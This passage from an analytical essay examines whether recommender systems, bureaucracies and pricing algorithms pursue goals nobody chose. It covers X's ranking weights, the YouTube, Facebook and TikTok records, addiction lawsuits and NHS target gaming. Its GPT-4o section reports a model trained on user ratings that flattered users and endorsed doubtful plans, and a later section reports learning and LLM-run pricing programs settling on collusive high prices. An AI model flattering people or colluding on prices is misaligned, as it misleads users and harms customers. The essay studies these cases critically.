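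The experiment comes close to showing an outcome that none of the users wants, but it doesn't support the idea that the platform itself wants that outcome. The company benefits when students stay, so it isn't strictly true that nobody wants the outcome. College students may feel more pressure than older users to keep up with their friends, and their answers are about a whole app, including messages and friends' posts, rather than its recommender.

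### Surveys of regret

Surveys reach more people than experiments, but it is harder to know what the answers mean. In *Teens, Social Media and Mental Health* (2025), the Pew Research Center found that 45% of American teenagers thought they spent too much time on social media. Some may want to use it less, while others may only be repeating what their parents and teachers say. The question also doesn't measure how much less they want to use it, or what they would give up to do so.

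In *Gen Z Has Regrets* (2024), Jonathan Haidt and Will Johnson reported a survey of about 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 27. Of those surveyed, 47% wished TikTok had never been invented, but only 15% wished the same of YouTube. Both services rely heavily on recommenders tuned for engagement, so this kind of ranking can't by itself explain the difference.

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, asked volunteers to report videos they regretted watching. *YouTube Regrets* (2021) found that YouTube had recommended 71% of the reported videos. That figure alone is not strong evidence against the recommender. A YouTube executive said in 2018 that recommendations were responsible for more than 70% of watch time, so regretted videos might come from recommendations about as often as any others. Mozilla's better evidence is that volunteers were 40% more likely to regret a recommended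 video than one they had searched for. But most volunteers never reported anything, and those who did may not be typical.

Public protest has similar weaknesses as evidence of what users want. *Recommender Systems and Algorithmic Hate* (Smith, Jayne and Burke, 2022) describes how users spread the hashtag #RIPTwitter in 2016, when Twitter moved from a chronological feed to a personalised one, and #RIPInstagram the following year. The paper discusses research that attributes much of the anger to a loss of control. Users can resent losing control over their feed even if they like what the new one shows them.

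### The case for engagement

Defenders of engagement can point out that people often say one thing and do another, and that economists usually trust people's behaviour more than their words. Someone may tell a researcher that they want more foreign news because it sounds better than asking for celebrity gossip. The results above also support engagement more than critics tend to admit. Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked feed overall, Facebook and Instagram users spent much less time there without ranking, and students wanted to be paid to give up TikTok.

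The best evidence for this defence comes from Epstein and colleagues' critical study of X. Likes and reposts matched people's stated values fairly well, and for Democrats, reposts matched those values better than posts from accounts they had chosen to follow did. A feed that weighted likes and reposts more heavily than replies might therefore reflect people's values much better while still optimising for engagement.

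Whether a company has a commercial reason to show people what they say they want may also depend on how long it waits before judging a change. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using survey answers in ranking can improve user retention. If this is generally true, a company that optimises for return visits over several months has such a reason, while one that optimises for the next click may not.

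The evidence from TikTok and Instagram limits this argument. Students who would pay for an app to disappear keep coming back to it while their friends are there, and their return visits look the same as those of students who love it, so even a long-term metric can overstate how much people value a service. The political tweets are also a problem for the defence, because Twitter's users would have liked the tweets they saw more if they had just been shown the newest ones from accounts they followed.

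### Where the gap comes from

These studies show that what a feed promotes can differ from what people endorse, but the size of the difference depends on the measure. It is close to zero for tweets overall, modest for political tweets, and may reach almost a third of the time people spend on social media. These differences alone don't show who or what is responsible for them.

A company may have chosen to accept the gap between what users want and what its system shows them. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) explains that platforms sell advertising and so try to maximise how much people use them. Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025), in *Recommending With, Not For*, add that designers and business teams set a recommender's goals, while users mostly take part only when the company measures their reactions. On this account, Twitter showed people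 political tweets they didn't want because its managers cared more about time spent on the service.

The gap could also come from conflicts within users. A user may reply to posts they despise or keep watching videos past their own time limit. The ranking model can learn from this behaviour, predict it correctly, and still produce a feed that the user regrets.

The mismatch that Epstein and colleagues found may involve both the engineers' choice to give replies a large weight and users' tendency to reply to posts that offend them. Together, these would be enough to fill a feed with offensive posts, even if the engineers didn't want such posts and the software had no goal beyond the formula they gave it.

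X could test this explanation by reducing the weight on replies for a large random group of users and training a separate model on their data. If the feed moved closer to those users' values and stayed there after several rounds of retraining, the original weight would be enough to explain the mismatch. If confrontational posts returned, X would first have to check whether those posts were increasing some other action that it rewards, such as video views.

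## Audits, published code and internal documents

After Epstein and colleagues' study came out in August 2026, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the part of the model that predicts replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", and that staff knew this. In July, they had already given extra weight to replies to friends' posts, which he said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

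For any such record, we can ask who chose the objective and whether the result surprised them. Bier gave no data, but his post helps answer both questions. People at X chose the weight on replies, and they knew its effect by the time they changed it. In Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, gives the more innocent explanation that platforms misinterpret angry engagement as a desire for more of the same. If Bier is right, X's model ranked posts on that mistaken basis, but staff had recognised the mistake by the time they changed the weight.

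### The weights X published

Twitter first published its ranking weights in 2023. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* extracts a newer set from X's August 2026 release. JOPR is one blogger who read the code with AI's help, so the right-hand column is less certain than the left. The August figure for "not interested" comes from Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
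|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by a friend | 13.5 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

A "friend" here means someone who follows the user and is followed back. According to Social Media Today, a reply in 2023 earned a further 75 points if the post's author answered it.

Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 2% chance of replying to it. A stranger's provocative post has a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.02% chance of a report. With the 2023 weights, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32, and the provocative post scores 0.02 + 0.54 − 0.07 = 0.49 and ranks first. With the August 2026 weights, the photo scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45 and the provocative post scores 0.17. Without the bonus for friends, the photo would score 0.15 and the provocative post would still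 rank first.

Bier called the bonus a "15x boost", but in JOPR's reading the code adds 15 to the ordinary weight of 5, so a friend's reply counts four times as much. JOPR also corrects a popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes. That number is the report weight of 234 divided by the like weight of 0.5, but the report weight multiplies the predicted chance that a particular user will report the post, not the number of reports it has received.

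The weights have kept changing since August. Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and −55.72. The first two changes increased its size by exactly 10%, and the last by almost exactly 5%. It looks as if someone is setting the weight by hand, although a simple automatic rule could produce the same numbers. Mick also reports that X now labels posts that fish for replies and that, according to its documentation, predicted replies to such posts don't count in the ranking. He couldn't confirm that this was live. If it is, X has had to respond to creators who learned what the formula rewards, so at least some of the pressure to get round the rules comes from people.

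Published code is limited evidence, however. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* notes that two models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than two models trained on different data with the same algorithm. X has never published the data. Published code also goes out of date. Amnesty International (2025) assessed X's public code a year after racist riots in Britain, during which false claims about a killer's religion and immigration status had spread on the site. But Social Media Today says X hadn't updated the 2023 release before January 2026, so the code may not have matched what was running during the riots. A ranking formula also can't show how much of the claims' spread was due to the ranking and how much was due to users.

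### YouTube's billion hours

Internal accounts can explain why a company chose its objective, which code rarely does. YouTube's move to watch time is unusually well documented because Cristos Goodrow, an engineer who pushed for it, described it in John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). YouTube used to favour videos that got many clicks, which rewarded misleading titles. In 2011, Goodrow urged its leaders to optimise for watch time alone. The company changed its recommendations the following year and set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day, which it reached in 2016.

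Goodrow compared two imaginary videos about tying a bow tie. One teaches the knot in a minute. The other lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, but the viewer may not be able to tie the knot at the end. He wanted YouTube to favour the longer one because he took longer viewing as a sign of a happier viewer. Kleinberg and colleagues use their model to warn against this inference. Here an engineer made it openly, and the software didn't have to learn it.

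The book also describes something close to the disturbance test. YouTube stopped recommending some lurid, tabloid-style videos, and after three weeks watch time had fallen by half a percent. After three months, it had risen above its old level. The recovery seems to point to watch time as the system's goal, but Goodrow credits the viewers, who he says looked for more satisfying videos once the lurid ones were harder to find. YouTube hasn't published data that could show how much of the recovery came from the viewers and how much from the recommender.

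In a 2021 post on YouTube's blog, Goodrow wrote that the company had since learned that not all watch time is equal and now surveys viewers about whether their time was well spent. So people chose the objective, and some of its results surprised them.

### Facebook's points for comments and reshares

Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018 that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions", such as conversations between friends and relatives. He said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In September 2021, Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal published internal documents showing that staff also wanted the change to reverse a decline in comments and other forms of engagement.

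The documents include the points system, in which a like was worth 1 point, a reaction such as "love" or "angry" was worth 5, and a substantial comment or reshare was worth 30, with adjustments for how close the two people were. Staff soon found that posts people argued about did very well under these rules. Internal researchers wrote that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told Facebook that they had changed what they posted. One party in Poland estimated that the new algorithm had led it to go from 50% to 80% negative posts.

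Nobody at Facebook seems to have asked for angrier politics, so this is good evidence of an unintended result. But the parties' staff wrote the angry posts deliberately.

Management's response is more revealing than the original mistake. Data scientists proposed removing the boost for posts likely to travel through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for civic and health topics. According to an internal note from April 2020, Zuckerberg didn't think the company could extend it widely, and would not launch the change if it came with "a material tradeoff" against the interactions metric. (Facebook said it had a team to find and reduce such side effects, and that any ranking system can promote some objectionable content.)

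Facebook also kept giving extra points for "angry" reactions until September 2020, when it cut their weight to zero. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post that company data scientists then found less misinformation and graphic violence in people's feeds. According to one document, users' activity was unaffected. So anger seems to have been neither a goal of the learning loop nor an important means of getting activity. However, these are press accounts of internal research that outsiders can't fully check.

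### TikTok's stated objectives

TikTok tells the public that its mission is to inspire creativity and bring joy. An internal document for employees, which Ben Smith described in the New York Times in December 2021, gives its "ultimate goal" as more daily active users. To reach that goal, TikTok optimised for retention (whether people come back) and time spent. The document included a simplified version of the score:

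$P_{\text{like}} V_{\text{like}} + P_{\text{comment}} V_{\text{comment}} + E_{\text{playtime}} V_{\text{playtime}} + P_{\text{play}} V_{\text{play}}$

Each $P$ is a predicted probability, $E$ is the expected playing time, and each $V$ is the value that TikTok places on the action. The formula has the same structure as X's. The document also said that repeatedly showing someone the same sort of video would bore them into closing the app, so TikTok's engineers did not aim only for the next view.

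How TikTok judged its own time-limit tool suggests how seriously it took this goal. In October 2024, NPR reported on poorly redacted passages in Kentucky's lawsuit against the company. According to the complaint, the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, and TikTok measured its success partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. TikTok replied that the complaint quoted selectively and used outdated documents. The passages quote internal material, but they are still allegations, because a plaintiff chose them and no court had tested them.

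### What juries and regulators have found

A Los Angeles jury did consider such material in March 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley or K.G.M., said that using YouTube and Instagram from an early age had led to addiction and damaged her mental health. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury found that both companies had been negligent in designing and running their platforms, had failed to warn users of known risks, and had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud". The jury, which was not unanimous, awarded $6 million and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta.

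According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, the judge had told jurors to ignore the content of posts and videos because American law largely protects companies from liability for what users post. The case was therefore about endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. This limits what the verdict can show about recommenders, since a feed can be endless without any ranking.

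KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) goes further, saying the jury concluded that the companies deliberately built their apps to be addictive. A finding of negligence means only that a company failed to take reasonable care, which it can do without wanting anyone to become addicted. The finding of malice, oppression or fraud comes closer to a judgement about intent.

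Jurors saw much evidence about what Meta's staff wanted and knew. Hindustan Times' *Meta, YouTube negligence* quotes one document that states an aim: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens". Facebook's own researchers had earlier described an effect on teenagers, some of whom wished they could spend less time on Instagram but couldn't stop. The researchers called this "an addict's narrative". Neither document suggests that Meta's leaders wanted teenagers to feel like addicts, but the research gave the company reason to expect that some would.

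Both companies deny the claims. Meta says teenage mental health is too complex to link to a single app, and Google says YouTube is a streaming platform rather than a social media site. The judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports, and YouTube appealed a few days later.

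Most of the other American cases have so far ended in settlements, which don't establish whether the claims were true. In August 2026, Meta settled with 52 attorneys-general and agreed to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers. *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts the cost at more than $18 billion, while *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (Kanefield, Kron and Craghan, 2026) gives $17.1 billion. A second Los Angeles trial was due to start in November. By the end of October, Meta, TikTok and YouTube had settled with the two teenage plaintiffs, leaving only Snap expected to face the jury, according to *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (The Korea Times, 2026).

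The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks that arise from their design, including their algorithms. The European Commission opened proceedings over addictive design against TikTok in February 2024 and against Meta that May. In February 2026, it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and said TikTok hadn't properly assessed how these could harm users' well-being. TikTok rejected the finding, which is provisional, and has a right to respond before any final decision.

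### Pressing "not interested"

A company's documents can show what its staff wanted, but an outside audit can check how the system responds when a user wants something else. Mozilla's 2022 report *Does This Button Work?* describes such a test of YouTube. Almost 23,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that put a "stop recommending" button on videos. The button sent YouTube a different signal for each group of volunteers, and no signal for a control group. The researchers then estimated how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones volunteers had rejected.

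| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

A later audit got a very different result for the same "not interested" button. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick had automated accounts watch many videos on one topic, then tested ways to remove that topic from the recommendations. Pressing the button removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page, on average, and worked better than any other method tested. It had little effect on the recommendations shown beside a video that was playing.

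Both results may be right. An automated account keeps pressing the button and never goes back to watching similar videos, while a person may reject one video about a celebrity and watch another the next day. Mozilla also counted similar videos as unwanted, although someone who rejects one football video may still like football. YouTube replied to Mozilla that its controls deliberately don't block whole topics, because doing so could create echo chambers.

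Resistance to a user's instructions is one thing we would expect from a system with a separate goal, but it can have more ordinary explanations, and X's code provides a good one. In that code, pressing "not interested" serves mostly as evidence that raises the predicted chance that the user will reject similar posts. With the August weights, a rise of one percentage point lowers a post's score by 0.43, so a post that the user is very likely to reply to or share can still rank highly. The company could have made the button a filter, like the one for muted keywords, so its weakness is evidence of the designers' priorities more than of the software's.

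An audit would give better evidence of a separate goal if it found the system working around an instruction. For example, after users rejected gambling videos, the system might recommend videos about poker players' lives that led back to gambling videos, even though cookery videos would have kept those users watching just as long. Neither audit tested for this.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, the model that most people used in ChatGPT. After OpenAI updated the model on 25 April 2025, users quickly noticed that it praised bad ideas and encouraged doubtful plans. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published two explanations, the longer one on 2 May.

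The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI wrote that the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It thought user feedback had probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. Williams and colleagues had produced much the same effect with simulated users the year before.

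People at OpenAI also had a chance to stop the launch. Some of the company's expert testers said beforehand that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other evaluations looked good, and users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. The New York Times reported in November 2025, citing employees, that users in the test were also more likely to come back each day. OpenAI later called the decision to launch a mistake and said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

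According to the evidence OpenAI has published, training reinforced flattery because users rated it highly, the updated model did better in the A/B test, and managers gave the metrics more weight than the testers' judgement. Nobody intended or expected the flattery, but people chose the rating signal and the launch rule. After people removed the update, nothing in the training and launch process restored it.

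When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they missed the old model's warmth, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. The users' wishes, and OpenAI's wish to keep them as customers, can explain this without assuming that the system protects itself by making people fond of it. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. By then, several families had sued the company, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged relatives who harmed themselves. OpenAI disputes these allegations.

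### The company's goal, or the loop's discovery?

One reading of these cases is that the goal belongs to the company and the software carries it out. This fits the main objective in each case, since people at YouTube chose watch time, people at Facebook chose the points for comments, and people at TikTok chose retention. The other reading is that the learning loop produced something nobody intended. This fits many of the methods that turned out to serve those objectives, such as angry politics at Facebook and flattery at OpenAI, which managers hadn't asked for.

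The readings conflict only if an unintended method has become a goal in itself. If it has, it should keep coming back after people remove its reward. Bier says ragebait fell sharply when X changed the weights. Harmful content at Facebook became rarer when angry reactions stopped counting. Much of GPT-4o's flattery, if not all of it, went away when OpenAI withdrew the update. Each of these reports comes from the company or its staff and covers a fairly short time, but they all suggest that the method had not become a goal in itself.

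When the records show resistance to correction, it usually comes from management. Facebook's data scientists knew how to reduce the spread of harmful reshares in 2019, but the company held back to protect a metric. This supports attributing a goal to the platform, although executives chose that goal and could say what it was. The two readings can also apply to the same case at different times, since nobody intended the harm in 2018, but by 2020 managers had read about it and decided to accept it.

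This evidence is biased, though. Leaked memos and court exhibits record what employees noticed and wrote down, and plaintiffs' lawyers look for passages that suggest knowledge or intent. Internal documents would not mention a tendency that no employee spotted, so they are much better at showing that a company knew about a harm than at ruling out one that the optimisation loop produced on its own.

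### Whether talk of a system's goals excuses its owners

Some philosophers worry that attributing goals to software lets its owners avoid responsibility. Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham coined the term "agency laundering" for this in a 2019 paper. A company launders its agency if it hands a decision to a technology and this obscures its own responsibility for the result. Saying "the algorithm did it" would be a crude example. In 2017, Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant raised a related concern that people could avoid liability by shifting it to machines with legal personhood. A machine with no assets can't pay damages, and a court can't usefully punish it.

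Others think that refusing to talk about a system's goals leaves a gap in responsibility. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that when a machine learns from experience, its makers may be unable to predict what it will do, so it can seem unfair to hold them responsible. In his paper on group agency and AI, List draws on how the law treats companies. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to act as moral agents or someone has agreed to accept liability.

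Identifying what a system pursues also has a practical use. If a regulator bans infinite scroll but the loop still optimises for time spent, retraining may produce another way to keep people watching. A rule about the outcome is harder to get around. Meta's settlement with the states is a step towards such rules, since the changes it covers include limits on teenagers' daily screen time. This argument applies whether the goal is the loop's own or one that Meta gave it.

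Saying that a recommender system has goals doesn't seem to logically excuse the company that runs it, because two parties can be responsible for the same thing. A dog may want to bite the postman, but its owner is still liable for leaving the gate open. Companies can still use such language to deflect blame, though. An executive who says that the feed "learned" to promote anger may be telling the truth but leaving out that someone at the company decided to keep it that way.

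Neither the Los Angeles jury nor the European Commission had to decide whether machines have goals. Negligence depends on whether a company took reasonable care, and the Digital Services Act covers risks from a platform's design whether or not anyone intended them. What the company knew can still matter a great deal. In Los Angeles, half of the damages were punitive, based on a finding of malice, oppression or fraud. A company might defend itself against punitive damages by arguing that nobody expected the effect at launch, but that defence gets weaker once its own researchers have described the effect in a slide presentation.

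## Case histories of bureaucracies and markets

Long before anyone built a recommender system, sociologists worried that organisations drift away from their purposes. Bureaucracies are easier to study than platforms, because inspectors have checked their figures and their staff have answered questions at inquiries. If large organisations pursue objectives that none of their members holds, some of these cases should show it.

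### Rules that become ends in themselves

The American sociologist Robert Merton's 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* gave the classic account of displacement of goals, in which "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". An office needs its officials to be predictable, so it trains them to follow the rules strictly and rewards them with promotion by seniority and a pension. In time they come to value the rules for their own sake, even when following them defeats the rules' purpose.

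One of his examples is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen wanted American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. The Department of Labor ruled that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he went there on an American ship with an American expedition.

In Merton's account, the displaced goal belongs to the officials, who have come to care about the rules in a way the founders didn't intend. On a less psychological explanation, the official who turned Balchen down may have thought the ruling absurd but feared that making an exception would harm their career. Seniority and pensions, which Merton counts among the causes, would encourage this kind of caution too. To tell the two explanations apart, it would help to know whether officials still insist on a rule when nobody is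 punished for ignoring it.

### Targets in the English health service

Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the English health service's targets in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006). From 2001 the government published an annual rating, from zero to three stars, for every NHS trust, the local organisations that run hospitals and ambulances. The last ratings came out in July 2005, according to Bevan and Hood's *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?* (2006). A poor rating embarrassed a trust publicly, and its managers could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood call the system "targets and terror".

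Reported performance improved quickly, but inspectors also found gaming, meaning ways to meet a target while missing its point.

| Target | Reported improvement | Gaming that inspectors and surveys found |
|---|---|---|
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes | Some trusts managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst managed nearly 70% in 2002–03 | A third of trusts had "corrected" response times to under 8 minutes |
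| Emergency departments deal with patients within 4 hours | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals cancelled operations during the measurement period and kept patients waiting in ambulances outside |
| Nobody waits more than 12 months for a planned admission | Almost nobody did by March 2003 | Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records |

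Another target required hospitals to give emergency patients a bed within 12 hours of admission. Some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. In the worst case Bevan and Hood describe, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target didn't cover. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, and this is probably an underestimate.

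Nobody at that hospital wanted patients to go blind. Patients went blind because the hospital chased the target, and nothing suggests that it would have caused blindness in some other way if chasing the target had not. The goals behind this belonged to identifiable people, namely ministers who wanted shorter waiting times and managers who wanted to keep their jobs.

The history of the ambulance target supports this reading. The 8-minute target had existed since 1996, yet some trusts were still missing it badly four years later. Performance jumped only when the target began to count heavily towards a trust's star rating. If rules became ends in themselves just by lasting long enough, one would expect ambulance staff to have cared about this one earlier. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland didn't use star ratings, and in March 2003 between 10% and 22% of patients on their waiting lists had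 waited more than a year.

Ministers had their own reasons not to check the figures closely. Trusts supplied much of the data on which the government judged them, and nobody audited it systematically. In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients left the department within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed said they had. A manager could therefore report a doubtful figure that a minister was glad to announce. Neither would have said that the health service existed to produce good figures, so this case comes closer to an objective nobody holds. But both gained from the figures, and that is enough to explain what they did without attributing a further goal to the health service.

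The targets did some good as well. LSE quotes the journalist Nicholas Timmins as saying there is "no doubt" that the approach worked, because it made managers concentrate on waiting times. But Bevan and Hood say that nobody knows how much of the improvement was real.

### How sellers can keep prices high without agreeing to

Investigators can ask who changed a hospital's figures, but prices are harder to trace to anyone's decision, especially when each seller uses software to set them.

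Suppose two petrol stations on the same road each earn €100 a day if both charge a low price and €150 a day if both charge a high price. A station that undercuts its rival earns €200 a day until the rival responds, after which both earn €100 a day for five days before prices recover. If the rival takes a week to respond, undercutting gains 7 × €50 = €350 and then loses 5 × €50 = €250, so it is profitable. If the rival's software responds after one day, undercutting gains €50 and loses €250. Each station then earns most by keeping its price high, even if the owners never speak to each other.

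People can work this out, but it was unclear whether simple learning programs would. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this with Q-learning, the trial-and-error method used in several of the recommender simulations. Two programs sold competing products in a simulated market. Each repeatedly chose one of 15 prices, based only on what both had charged last time, and was designed to maximise its own long-run profit. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't instructed to cooperate.

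The researchers measured how far the programs got from competition towards monopoly:

$\Delta = \dfrac{\bar{\pi} - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$

Here $\bar{\pi}$ is the average profit per seller once the programs settle down, $\pi^N$ is the profit under ordinary competition, and $\pi^M$ is the profit if the sellers set prices together like a monopoly. Across a wide range of learning settings, $\Delta$ was between 70% and 90%. If each seller would earn €100 under competition and €200 under monopoly, that range means an average profit of €170 to €190. In the version the researchers studied most closely, $\Delta$ was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

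### Is the high price a goal of the pair?

This experiment includes the disturbance test that is hard to run on a real platform. After the programs had settled on their prices, Calvano and colleagues forced one to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, the first kept its own price low, and then both returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money for the program that made it in more than 95% of cases. In 92% of sessions, the programs would have returned to their usual prices from any starting point.

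So two programs can restore a high price that nobody specified, even after an outsider disturbs it. By the cybernetic test, that price looks like a goal of the pair.

Other results count against this. When the programs gave much less weight to future profit, $\Delta$ fell to 16%, not far above what rounding in the list of available prices could produce by itself. It was also low when the programs had no memory of past prices and so couldn't respond to a price cut. High prices were therefore a means to each program's own profit, and prices fell when keeping them high no longer served that end.

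When the sellers had different costs, the programs settled on prices that gave a disproportionate share of the gains to the seller with higher costs, and $\Delta$ fell to 71% in the most unequal case. A single owner of both businesses would instead shift sales towards the one with lower costs, because that raises total profit. The pair therefore behaved like two separate agents that had found an arrangement acceptable to both, rather than a single agent maximising joint profit. Each program's own objective explains what it does, so there is no need to attribute a third objective to the pair.

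Nobody specified this price in the experiment, but in a real market any seller would welcome it, and only the customers would object.

Real sellers also might not wait for such programs to learn. At typical settings the programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, which would take 97 years at one price change an hour. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that the time scale is an open problem, though prices started to rise long before the programs settled.

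Newer experiments have made the markets and the software more realistic. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025), demand rises and falls, and Q-learning programs still earn more than they would under competition. Programs that put less weight on the future lower prices in booms but keep them fairly high in downturns, and those that put even less weight on it charge competitive prices in both. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that sellers run by large language models also reached high prices, and did so quickly because the models were already trained. Small changes to the wording of the models' instructions changed how high prices went, so whoever writes the instructions is partly responsible for the prices, even if the instructions never mention rivals.

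### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the same thing at German petrol stations. Stations there must report every price change to the authorities at once, so the researchers had detailed prices for the whole country. But they had no list of stations that used pricing software. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain in an article of the same title that they instead looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its price and how fast it reacted to rivals, oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as having adopted the software if it had at least two such changes within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly around the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

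Well-managed stations might be more likely to buy the software and also earn more without it, so the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of whether head office was encouraging adoption, which shouldn't depend on how well any one station is run. They estimate that adoption raised margins (the gap between retail and wholesale prices) by about 15%. The effect was much stronger for stations with local competitors than for those without. In areas with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher if all of them had adopted the software than if none had. A 2020 draft by Assad, Clark and colleagues put the increase for pairs of stations at 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank.

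Better demand forecasting would presumably also help a station with no rivals, so these results suggest that the software weakened competition. The timing also fits learning. In the draft, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations in a pair had adopted the software, and the stations became more likely to match each other's price cuts immediately, but not each other's price rises.

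The researchers stress that they have no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any company. They inferred which stations used software but couldn't see which software it was. If neighbouring stations had the same supplier, its engineers might have known more about the outcome than "nobody specified it" suggests. According to Clark and Ershov, software developers say that most customers let the programs run without human intervention.

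### Who has broken the law?

Competition law in most countries forbids agreements between rivals, so sellers whose programs learn high prices independently may not be breaking it. Courts and legislators have so far dealt mainly with an easier case, in which rivals use the same software. In August 2025 an American appeals court ruled against Las Vegas hotel guests who had sued over pricing software that several hotels used. It held that the hotels' separate agreements to license the software did not restrain trade.

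The US Department of Justice had more success with RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that RealPage used confidential data from competing landlords to help them all charge more. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to stop using rivals' current private data to set rents and to train its models on private data only once it is at least a year old. A California law that took effect in January 2026 covers shared pricing algorithms more broadly and makes it easier to bring such cases.

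None of this would clearly apply to Calvano and colleagues' two programs, which have only a market in common. Clark and Ershov mention a remedy that isn't possible with human sellers. Before a pricing program is released, regulators could test it in a simulated market by cutting a rival's price and seeing whether the program responds in a way that keeps prices high.

### Corporations as slow AI

Several writers have described companies as a type of artificial intelligence. In his December 2017 talk *Dude, You Broke the Future!*, the novelist Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI". He argued that a company has to bring in money to survive, whatever its stated purpose, and may come to change its surroundings to keep the money coming, for instance by influencing regulation.

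The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument the same month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI resembled a technology company pursuing growth at any cost. He said both lack insight, meaning the ability to step back and ask whether the goal is worth pursuing. He granted that executives are capable of insight, but said capitalism doesn't reward them for using it.

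In *The Economist* in 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi likened markets, bureaucracies and large language models to shoggoths, the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's stories that escape their makers' control. All three condense more information than any person could handle into a price, an official category or a sentence. The comparison is about how these systems process information and doesn't imply that any of them wants something. In a 2025 article in *Science* with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, Farrell and Shalizi argued that it is a mistake to think of large models mainly as intelligent agents.

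The health-service cases show a weakness in Stross's and Chiang's version, which is that a company or hospital contains people who can object, resign or change the rules, while no part of a ranking model can do so. In 2000, St George's, a London hospital trust, twice reported its own poor results in heart and lung transplants and stopped the operations before the government made it do so. Bevan and Hood call such organisations "saints". However, staff who object inside a company often lose the argument, as OpenAI's testers did over GPT-4o.

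Companies are also slow, which gives outsiders time to react, and they write things down, so courts can read their emails. It is less clear that companies are easier to inspect than pricing programs. Calvano and colleagues knew exactly what each program would do in every possible situation, which no court will ever know about a manager, but they still couldn't find a simple description of the programs' strategies. A member of a human cartel may confess to secret meetings in return for a lighter penalty, but pricing programs hold no such meetings.

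### Institutions that no longer need people

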